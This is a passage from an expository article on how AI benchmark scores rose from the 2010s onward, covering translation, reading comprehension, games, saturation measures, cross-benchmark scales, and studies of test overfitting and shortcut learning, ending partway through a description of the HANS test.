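BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

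Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the professional translation, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and p₃ and p₄ are the shares for runs of three and four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the professional wrote "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine wrote "the cat sat on a mat". The four shares are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is 54, although only one small word differs. (In practice, researchers calculate the shares over the whole test set.)

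BLEU has no useful human baseline because another professional translator would choose different words from the reference translation and score far below 100 for a good translation. BLEU can rank similar systems on the same sentences, but a score of 35 does not mean that 35% of a translation is correct.

In 2014 the best English-to-German translation systems scored about 20.7 on BLEU. They translated phrase by phrase, using statistics from existing translations. Google's neural system scored 26.3 in 2016, and its Transformer raised the record to 28.4 in June 2017. The Transformer is a network design in which every word in a sentence can draw information directly from every other word, and almost all later language models use it. In 2018 a system with the same design scored 35.0 after training on much more data. The extra data consisted of more than 200 million German sentences paired with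 machine translations into English. The same system's translations scored 33.8 on a standardised version of BLEU.

Other measures of translation also improved. Perrault and colleagues list a Microsoft system that matched professional quality on Chinese–English news in 2018, as judged by human raters rather than BLEU. They also published tests by Intento, a company that compares commercial translation services. Between May 2017 and June 2019, the best services improved most from Chinese to English, followed by English to German and Russian to English. Intento attributed the differences mainly to the popularity of each language pair, because companies collected more data for popular pairs and applied the newest methods to them first. The number of services rose from 8 in 2017 to 28 in 2020.

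### Reading comprehension

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. A system receives a paragraph and a question, and has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer it. The main score, F1, gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

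Precision and recall are calculated here from words. If the reference is "in late 1990" and the system marks "late 1990", precision is 100% because both marked words are correct, and recall is 67% because the system found two of the three reference words. This gives an F1 of 80%. The final score is the average over all questions.

On SQuAD 1.1, the first version of the SQuAD question-answering benchmark, F1 scores rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human baseline of 91.22 in September 2018, according to Stanford HAI. That baseline comes from scoring one person's answers against other people's answers to the same questions. A person can therefore lose points for marking slightly different words, even when both answers are sensible.

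SQuAD 2.0 appeared in 2018 because systems had improved so quickly on the original. It added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, which a system has to recognise and decline to answer. The best F1 score rose from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47 in March 2019, just above the human baseline. This took 10 months, compared with 25 months to reach the human level from a similar starting score on the first version.

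BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, explains much of the difference. Earlier systems had learned mostly from the questions in the benchmark. Google first trained BERT to fill in missing words in a huge collection of books and Wikipedia articles, then adjusted it to each task with a much smaller set of examples. BERT scored 93.2 on SQuAD 1.1 within weeks of the first systems passing the human baseline.

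### General language understanding

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, appeared in spring 2018 and tested whether a single system could handle nine language tasks. In one task, the system had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical, and in another, whether a film review was favourable. Several others required it to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The GLUE score is the average of the task scores, most of which use the percentage of correct answers.

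When GLUE appeared, the best score was 68.9. A model from OpenAI raised it to 72.8 in June 2018, and BERT reached 80.5 in October 2018, the largest single gain. The human baseline of 87.1 came from online workers who had read short instructions and seen a few examples, so it reflects the performance of attentive amateurs rather than linguists. Perrault and colleagues noted that systems passed this baseline in June 2019, a little over a year after the benchmark's release. By October 2019, Google's T5 had scored 89.7.

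GLUE's creators had already released a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. It has eight tasks, chosen because they were easy for people but hard for the systems of the time. One task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The creators' best system, based on BERT, scored 71.5, and online workers scored 89.8. Five months later T5 reached 88.9. It treated every task as turning one text into another, so that the same model could answer questions, classify sentences and translate.

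The last point took longer than the previous seventeen. In autumn 2019, forecasters in an exercise run by the AI Index and the website Metaculus gave a 90% chance that a single model would score at least 90 by May 2020, but none did. Microsoft's DeBERTa was the first to pass the human baseline, around the start of 2021, and reached 90.3 only with a combination of several models.

Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed both benchmarks, told the AI Index in 2019 that researchers were solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up". But he thought nobody had yet solved language understanding in a satisfying way.

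### Games

Games don't need a separate human baseline if people can play against the machine. Programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves had already beaten world champions at checkers in 1995 and chess in 1997. The new programs of the 2010s learned to play, and some could learn many different games.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is a set of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. A program sees only the picture on the screen and the score, and chooses what to do with the joystick. Because the games use very different points systems, researchers convert each result to a common scale:

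Normalised score = 100 × (program's points − random player's points) ÷ (human's points − random player's points)

A score of zero means no better than pressing buttons at random, and 100 means as good as a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In February 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published results for a program called DQN on 49 games. It scored at least 75 on 29 of them, using the same design and settings for every game. DQN combined reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that lead to reward, with a deep network that interpreted the screen.

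Scores on individual games varied widely around the average. DQN far outscored the tester at Breakout, where players earn points every few seconds, but made no progress at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any. In 2017, a system from Microsoft-owned Maluuba reached the maximum of 999,900 points in Ms. Pac-Man. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of an enlarged set.

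Go has too many possible moves for the search methods that worked in chess, and the best programs at the start of the decade played like strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, which greatly reduced the search. It learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself.

- October 2015: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0.
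- March 2016: it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.
- May 2017: a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0.
- October 2017: DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0.

A match result is less informative than a benchmark score. Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 shows that AlphaGo was stronger than he was, but not how much stronger, or how quickly Go programs had improved before then.

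Programs also beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017. In 2018 a team of programs from OpenAI beat amateurs at the video game Dota 2, under some restrictions, but lost to professionals.

### Where systems still did poorly in 2019

Perrault and colleagues named two benchmarks on which performance was still low. One was the Allen Institute for AI's AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which is unrelated to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. ARC contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams, usually with four possible answers. The institute ran two simple programs on the questions, one that looked up similar sentences and one that counted which words tend to occur together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the rest became the Easy Set.

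When the ARC benchmark appeared in April 2018, the best systems scored barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing on its Challenge Set, which was designed to produce low scores at first. By September 2019 the best score on that set had risen by about 40 points to 67.7%, and the best score on the Easy Set was 85.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the Challenge Set in 2023, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes leading models.

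The case for slow progress is stronger on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, designed to test whether machines can learn a new concept from very few examples, as people do. In the best-known task, a system is shown one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20. In other tasks, it has to break a character into pen strokes, draw new examples of it, or invent new characters that would fit an alphabet.

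People had an error rate of about 4.5% on the matching task. In 2015, the challenge's creators published a program with an error rate of 3.3%, but they had built in knowledge of how people draw with a pen. Neural networks still performed worse than this program in 2019. Over the previous three years, they had improved notably at matching but much less at the other tasks. Brenden Lake, one of the creators, said that the challenge had no official leaderboard and that no single number could sum it up. Developers of today's leading models rarely report results on it, so there is no current score to compare with those for ARC.

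Systems also scored below people on questions about pictures. In the Visual Question Answering challenge, a system answers an open question about a photograph. The best accuracy was 75.3% in 2019 and 76.4% in 2020. People, who often disagreed with each other or phrased the same answer differently, scored 80.8%. Systems have since passed that human baseline. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning, in which a system must also choose the right reason for its answer, the best score rose from 44 in 2018 to 70.5 in 2020, still well below the human score of 85.

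Video was even harder. In the ActivityNet challenge, a system has to find when a particular activity starts and ends in a long recording. Average precision for games of rock-paper-scissors more than doubled in 2020, but only to 15%, and drinking coffee was harder to detect.

### Who kept the record

A benchmark's creators usually maintained its official results. They withheld the answers to the test items, scored the systems that people submitted and ranked them on a public leaderboard. This worked well for a single test, but anyone who wanted to compare progress across AI had to visit dozens of websites and read hundreds of papers.

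In June 2017, Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, published the AI Progress Measurement project, an early attempt to bring benchmark results together. The public document contained data and charts for tasks in vision, speech, language and games, and anyone could correct it or add results. The AI Index began publishing its own charts later that year.

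Papers With Code, which Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started in 2018, became much larger than either. The website linked research papers to their code and collected reported scores in thousands of leaderboards that users could edit. It also imported data from earlier collections, including the foundation's. Facebook acquired it in December 2019. Perrault and colleagues used its leaderboards for several of their vision charts, and they thank Stojnic, among others, for data.

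Meta, formerly Facebook, closed the site in July 2025. Its address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Copies of the old data can still be downloaded, but nobody updates them. Links to the site's leaderboards in past AI Index reports no longer lead to the scores.

The loss matters because summaries contain errors that can be resolved only by checking the original records. The 2019 and 2021 editions of the AI Index give different starting scores for SQuAD 2.0 in May 2018, 62 and 66.3. The 2021 edition wrongly describes SQuAD's questions as multiple-choice and says that ImageNet's "error rate" improved from 85% to 99%, although those figures are for accuracy. The 2019 edition dates Ke Jie's defeat to March 2017, two months too early, and gives the human baseline for SuperGLUE as 89.9 in one place and 89.8 in another. These errors do not change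 the overall picture, but a four-point difference in a starting score is large enough to affect a calculated rate of progress.

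## How can gains on different benchmarks be compared?

A five-point gain can mean different things on two benchmarks. A system that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy halves its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 55% cuts them by only a tenth. Analysts can express such gains on several scales, and which gain looks larger often depends on the scale they choose.

### Scales for a single gain

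| Scale | From 90% to 95% | From 50% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy, in points | 5 | 5 |
| Relative rise in accuracy | 5.6% | 10% |
| Relative fall in errors | 50% | 10% |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Relative rise above a guessing floor of 25% | 7.7% | 20% |
| Share of the gap to a ceiling of 96% | 83% | 11% |
| Share of the gap to a human baseline of 94% | 125% | 11% |

The two gains are equal in points. The second is larger on both scales that compare the new score with the old one, and the first is larger on the other scales.

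Log-odds come from the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

Log-odds = ln (accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

A system that scores 90% gives nine right answers for each wrong one, and at 95% it gives 19, so its odds of being right more than double. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the odds only from 1 to 1.22. Unlike the error rate, log-odds (the logarithm of these odds) are symmetric around 50%, so a rise from 5% to 10% is as large as one from 90% to 95%.

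The floor is the score a system can get without any skill. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four possible answers and 50% on a test with two, so a rise from 50% to 55% on the two-answer test would be the first sign of any ability. The floor can be much higher if one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of the items have the same answer, a program that always gives it scores 90%.

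Mislabeled items lower the highest score that a perfect system would get. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a system that gets everything right scores about 96%, and one that scores 95% can gain only about one more point. A rise from 90% to 95% closes 83% of the remaining gap if the ceiling is 96%, but only half of it if the ceiling is 100%. For most benchmarks nobody has measured the ceiling, and when scores are near the top, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the share of the gap that a gain appears to close.

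Distance to a human baseline is easier to explain to outsiders. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, charted several benchmarks in this way, with the first result at −1 and human performance at 0:

Position = (score − human baseline) ÷ (human baseline − first result)

On this scale, T5's GLUE score of 89.7 is at +0.14, because the first result was 68.9 and the human baseline was 87.1. If the series had started with BERT's 80.5, the same score would be at +0.39. A score's position on the scale therefore depends on how good the first published system was and on which people took the test.

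The right scale depends on the purpose. The error rate is a sensible choice if all mistakes matter about equally, as in transcription. Log-odds are usually better for comparing ability, but only if the score is a percentage with a known floor and ceiling. BLEU, the translation measure, does not meet that condition.

Changing the scale also can't correct for the choice of test items. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most benchmarks are "grab-bags" of tasks whose scores have no natural unit. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model whose score rises by 20 points has solved 60 more problems, which could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics or a single new skill that applies to 60 similar problems. The essay concludes that such scores can roughly rank systems but that the slope of a curve means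 little. This seems too strict for a benchmark that stays the same for years, where a sudden jump at least shows that something changed. But the argument is a good reason not to equate ten points on one test with ten points on another.

### When is progress slowing?

The winning entries in the ImageNet contest show how a slowdown can depend on the scale.

| Year | Fall in error, in points | Relative fall in error | Rise in log-odds |
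|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.7 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 47% | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.29 |

In 2015, progress slowed in points but sped up on the other two scales. The accuracy curve started to flatten, even though that year's winner removed a larger share of the remaining errors than either of the previous two winners. In 2016, progress slowed on all three scales, so that slowdown doesn't depend on the choice of scale. It could still be a ceiling effect if bad labels caused much of the remaining 3% error rate.

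General statements about a field need the same caution. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2021 AI Index found gains on vision benchmarks were flattening. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink near that limit even if the technology is improving as fast as before.

### Saturation

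A benchmark is saturated once the best scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates the best systems. Reaching the human baseline is not enough, because systems may still differ clearly above it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a way to measure how far the top scores have bunched together:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Saturation index = e^(−R²)

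Here s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best. SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which is roughly the gap to expect from chance alone. If the top five systems have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If their scores are far apart, the index is close to 0.

Of 60 language benchmarks in current use, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, since luck matters less on a long test. Among benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the test items secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks had secret items.

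The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption, which makes it much less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated. The standard error shrinks as the number of test items grows, and Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best system scores 95% and the fifth best 93% on a test of 10,000 items. The index is 0.70 if the calculation uses the square root, 100, and practically zero if it uses the full 10,000. When they repeated their analysis with the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, but the ranking hardly changed.

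A high index also doesn't show that systems have mastered the task. The top five systems may all score around 40% because they share the same weakness. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation", which a new method can end.

### Curves for thousands of benchmarks

Ott and colleagues made the broadest survey of benchmark results from the 2010s, covering 3,765 benchmarks from Papers With Code (2,447 in vision and 1,318 in language) across 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more dates, so almost half had no trend to study.

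These benchmarks used hundreds of different measures, and nobody had worked out a floor and a ceiling for each. Ott and colleagues therefore compared each new record with the benchmark's own history:

r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) ÷ (M − A)

- R_i is the record numbered i in the series, counting from the first result.
- R_{i−1} is the record just before it.
- A, the "anchor", is the first result.
- M, the "maximum", is the last record in the data.
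- r_i is the relative improvement, meaning the share of the benchmark's whole gain that came with record i.

If the successive records on a benchmark are 60%, 70%, 78% and 80%, the total gain is 20 percentage points, and the three values of r are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first result has no r value because there is no earlier result to compare it with. For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, the sign was reversed first.

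The values of r for each benchmark add up to 1. A benchmark that improved in one step therefore gets an r of 1, whether it went from 90% to 95%, from 50% to 55%, or from 10% to 90%. The formula can show when a benchmark's gains came, but it can't be used to compare total progress between benchmarks.

Relative improvement is useful for comparing when gains occurred. In language, relative improvements were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered in 2018 and 2019, when BERT and similar models appeared. In vision, the timing varied by area. Image classification improved continuously from 2013, 3D vision progressed from 2016, and image generation from 2017.

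Ott and colleagues also sorted the curves by shape. They used only curves with at least five records spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several measures. They divided the curves into three groups using a self-organizing map, a kind of neural network that puts similar items together.

| Shape of curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
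| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Before sorting, every curve was stretched so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. A curve that levelled off at 99% therefore looks the same as one that levelled off at 60%. The first benchmark has probably reached its ceiling, but on the second, researchers may have run out of ideas or lost interest. Stretching also makes a curve's shape depend on when the data end. Records of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% form a straight line. If the next record is 95%, the first four are squeezed into the bottom third of the chart, and steady growth looks more like stagnation followed by a burst.

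Missing results have a similar effect, because two moderate steps look like one large step if the record between them is missing. To see how much was missing, Ott and colleagues read a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets. Fourteen reported records that Papers With Code lacked. Scaled up, this suggests that the website had about a third of all record results, though with only 14 such papers, the true share could be from about 20% to 55%. Some of the 241 bursts may therefore reflect gaps in the data.

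The true share of benchmarks that saturated early may be higher than 35%, because the requirement of five records probably excludes some of them. A benchmark would rarely collect five records if the second or third system already came close to the ceiling.

### How benchmarks are selected

*Dynatask* (2022) describes a routine in which researchers create a new benchmark to push progress further once models do very well on the accepted one. As a result, a chart of the benchmarks in use at any time nearly always shows fast gains.

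Suppose systems improve at a constant pace, with their log-odds on a test rising by 1.5 a year. Their yearly scores would be about 5%, 18%, 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The score rises by 32 points a year in the middle of the range but by only 4 at the end. If researchers drop the test when systems reach 82% and switch to a harder one on which the same systems score 18%, a chart of the scores will show two more gains of 32 points. Researchers can repeat this for as long as they keep building harder tests, so the steep lines on the chart would reflect when they replace tests, not an acceleration in AI.

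Some test-makers choose items because current models fail on them. For Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, online workers wrote examples to fool a particular model, and other people checked the answers. Kiela and colleagues report that models that scored over 90% on two older tests of the same skill could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of this one, where guessing would score about a third. The low starting score came from the selection of items, not from a decline in the models, and part of the later gain may only reflect that new models do not share the old model's particular weaknesses.

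Comparisons also tend to leave out benchmarks on which nobody makes progress, because researchers report few results on them and reports on AI progress rarely chart them. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that machine learning research concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. In Ott and colleagues' data, the most popular 10% of language datasets and 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The decade's best-known benchmark curves therefore come from a small group of tests that researchers put unusual effort into.

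The time a benchmark takes to saturate is somewhat better evidence of the pace of progress than the steepness of its curve. But that time also depends on how hard the benchmark was at the start, so two benchmarks are comparable only if the systems of the time started with similar scores on both.

### Who set the records

Record scores also depend on who works on a benchmark. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, examined about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code. They linked each result to its paper and grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using more than shared authorship. Communities were more likely to improve the record if they combined different kinds of institution and kept working on the same benchmark. Ott and colleagues summarise these successful communities as mostly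 American or Asian universities working with large technology companies such as Google and Facebook.

Part of this may be due to persistence rather than skill, because a group that submits ten systems has more chances to hold the record than a group that submits one. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn that their results can't be extrapolated beyond the benchmarks they selected, all of which were popular.

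Companies' contribution is clearer when gains are compared by size. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) ranked language papers that claimed a record by their average relative improvement over earlier results. Only two of the ten largest improvements came from universities, although universities wrote most of the papers. Three of the ten, none from a university, introduced new pre-trained models like BERT.

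A paper's relative gain in the ranking also depends on which earlier results it uses for comparison. The ten papers with the largest gains used results from January 2020 on average, while the ten with the smallest gains used results from August 2020. Older results are usually lower, so they are easier to beat by a wide margin. One paper claimed a record even though its scores were on average 18.8% worse than the earlier ones.

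### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores, as GLUE does with its tasks. *State-of-the-Art*, a study of benchmarking culture, calls this somewhat arbitrary. An average counts a five-point gain on a nearly solved task the same as a five-point gain on a hard one, and it requires every system to be scored on every task.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a method that avoids both problems. It is closely related to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

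Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as models become more capable.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to find the values that best reproduced all the scores at once. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks. If the same models score 90% on one and 20% on another, the second must be harder. A new model tested only on harder benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as an old one tested only on easier benchmarks. The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them with one benchmark, WinoGrande.

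The formula also shows when log-odds are a fair way to compare two benchmarks. It can be rewritten as:

Log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

A rise in log-odds is therefore the rise in capability multiplied by the slope. Equal rises on two benchmarks mean equal gains in capability only if the slopes are the same, and they often differ. The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. With these slopes, the gains from the beginning of this section are as follows.

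| Gain in score | Index points needed on WeirdML | Index points needed on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 55% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| From 90% to 95% | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| From 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Going from 90% to 95% on either benchmark takes almost four times as much added capability as going from 50% to 55%. But going from 50% to 55% takes more than twice as much on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope will also saturate quickly.

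Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year from 2023, about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they left out random sets of benchmarks, the rate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, so it doesn't depend on a few tests. But this check can't reveal a bias that all the tests share. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Benchmark developers also have the most reason to build tests that separate the models available at the time, which could stretch the scale wherever many models are close together.

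A more basic objection is that one number can't describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their capability scores predicted, and worse on a test of recognising places from photographs. People fit on the scale even less well. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which adds human baselines, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It uses four kinds of skill instead of one. A single number still works fairly well for comparing language models with each other. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for about 81% of the variation on average.

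### How far back the joined scale reaches

The joined scale covers almost none of the 2010s. The main analysis by Ho and colleagues starts in 2023 because they had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023. Including those models lowers the rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, but the early estimates are unreliable. Ten of the benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, date from 2016 to 2019, but most of the models in the data are much newer.

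Collecting more old scores would only partly help, because the method needs systems tested on several of the same benchmarks, and most systems of the 2010s could do only one kind of task. AlexNet, for example, could label photographs but not transcribe telephone calls, so it cannot link ImageNet to Switchboard. Language benchmarks are more promising from 2018, when researchers began to adapt the same pre-trained model, such as BERT, to many tests. But they trained a separate copy for each task, so the scores describe several specialized models rather than one general system.

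## Did higher scores mean more capable systems?

Higher scores mostly reflected more capable systems, but they often exaggerated the improvement. Researchers have tested this by rebuilding old tests, removing the clues that make items easy, correcting errors in the answer keys and re-running old methods. Some objections cast doubt on a whole trend, while others only reduce its estimated size or discredit a claim about one model.

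### Overfitting to a reused test

A system overfits when it learns patterns in some examples that do not hold for others. Researchers can cause this without training on the test items. If they try a hundred versions of a system and keep the one with the best test score, part of its lead is luck with those items. Thousands of researchers had used the same ImageNet photographs for years, so scores could in principle have kept rising without systems becoming more capable.

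Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the ImageNet test set. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, one source of the original images, and paid online workers to check the labels under much the same instructions as before. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new tests.

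| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10: an early deep network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Every ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on new photographs than on the original test set. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop they compared to losing about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the best ones lost the least. If years of tuning on the original test had caused overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most. Between AlexNet and the best model, top-1 accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original photographs and 28.2 points on the new ones.

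That comparison depends on the scale. The best model made 61% fewer errors than AlexNet on the original test but only 50% fewer on the new one, so the figures may hide a little overfitting. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the trend intact.

The drop seems to come mostly from harder photographs. Recht and colleagues built test sets of correctly labeled photographs that differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the labeled object. Models scored 2.1 points better on average than on the original test when the set contained only the photographs with the highest frequencies, and 11.8 points worse when the frequencies matched those of the original photographs.

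Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was also biased. About ten workers had judged each photograph, so its selection frequency was a rough estimate. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates from Flickr were of mixed quality. If eight out of ten workers accept a photograph from such a mixed pool, chance has probably inflated the result, and its true frequency is below 80%. The "matched" photographs were therefore harder to recognise than the originals. With 40 workers per photograph, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5, so the "five years" of lost progress were mostly an effect of how the new test was made.

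Two image benchmarks provide little evidence about machine learning in general. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for a shared test. Kaggle divides each test into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the competition, but their scores on the other, hidden part decide who wins. In most competitions the division is random, so a system that scores worse on the hidden part has probably overfitted.

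Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. Most exceptions had a very small test set or test data that had not been divided at random. In one competition, for example, the test data were brain recordings from seven people, which the organisers had divided by person. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a later study of automatic searches for the best model settings, found no harm from excessive searching in about 60% of cases.

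Overfitting to reused tests therefore does not undermine the trend of the 2010s, and it probably changed the size of the gains only slightly.

### Shortcuts in language tests

A new test made the same way as the old one has the same flaws, so a system that can find the right answers by a trick will usually score well on both. Several studies of language benchmarks looked for such tricks by changing the test questions.

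Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the paragraphs in SQuAD, the test in which a system answers a question by marking text in a Wikipedia paragraph. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

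A program generated most of these sentences by changing the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, adding a made-up answer of the right type and turning the result into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that contradicted the true answer.

| F1 score | 16 systems, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With one added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
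| With the most harmful of up to five sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The row with the random sentence gives the fairest comparison with people, because taking the worst of several results also penalizes people for the occasional mistakes they make on ordinary paragraphs. In that row, people's scores fell by 3.4 points and the systems' scores by nearly 29. Jia and Liang also tested four of the systems with meaningless ten-word strings, chosen to lower scores as much as possible, and the average score fell to 6.7.

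The trend held but weakened when a random distracting sentence was added to the SQuAD paragraphs. The best of the 16 systems led the simplest by 19.4 points, down from 30.7 on the original paragraphs. The ranking was also less stable than on ImageNet. One system that scored 76.9 on the original paragraphs fell just below another that had scored 69.3. A lead of a few points on SQuAD in 2017 was therefore weak evidence that one system read better than another.

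Other shortcuts came from the people who wrote the test items. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (one of the nine GLUE tasks), online workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the workers tended to reuse the same kinds of wording. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words such as "no", "never" and "nobody" were so common in contradictions that they often revealed the answer.

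Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program that saw only the hypothesis. It was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, when it should have done no better than guessing, about 35%. They called the items the program got right "easy" and the others "hard", and tested proper inference systems on both sets.

| MultiNLI, matched test | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
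| Weakest of three systems | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Strongest of three systems | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| Difference in points | 5.0 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

They concluded that researchers had overestimated the success of such systems. This is right about the level of the scores, but the same figures are reassuring about progress. The stronger system's advantage was more than three times as large on the hard items as on the easy ones, so it was not just better at spotting the workers' habits. (The hard items are not free of clues, however. In many of them the usual clue points to the wrong answer.)

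McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a more serious failure. They suspected that systems labeled a hypothesis as implied whenever its words also appeared in the premise. This rule works well on MultiNLI, whose training data contain 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

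Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items generated from templates, and half of them break the rule. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut:

- Word overlap: the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
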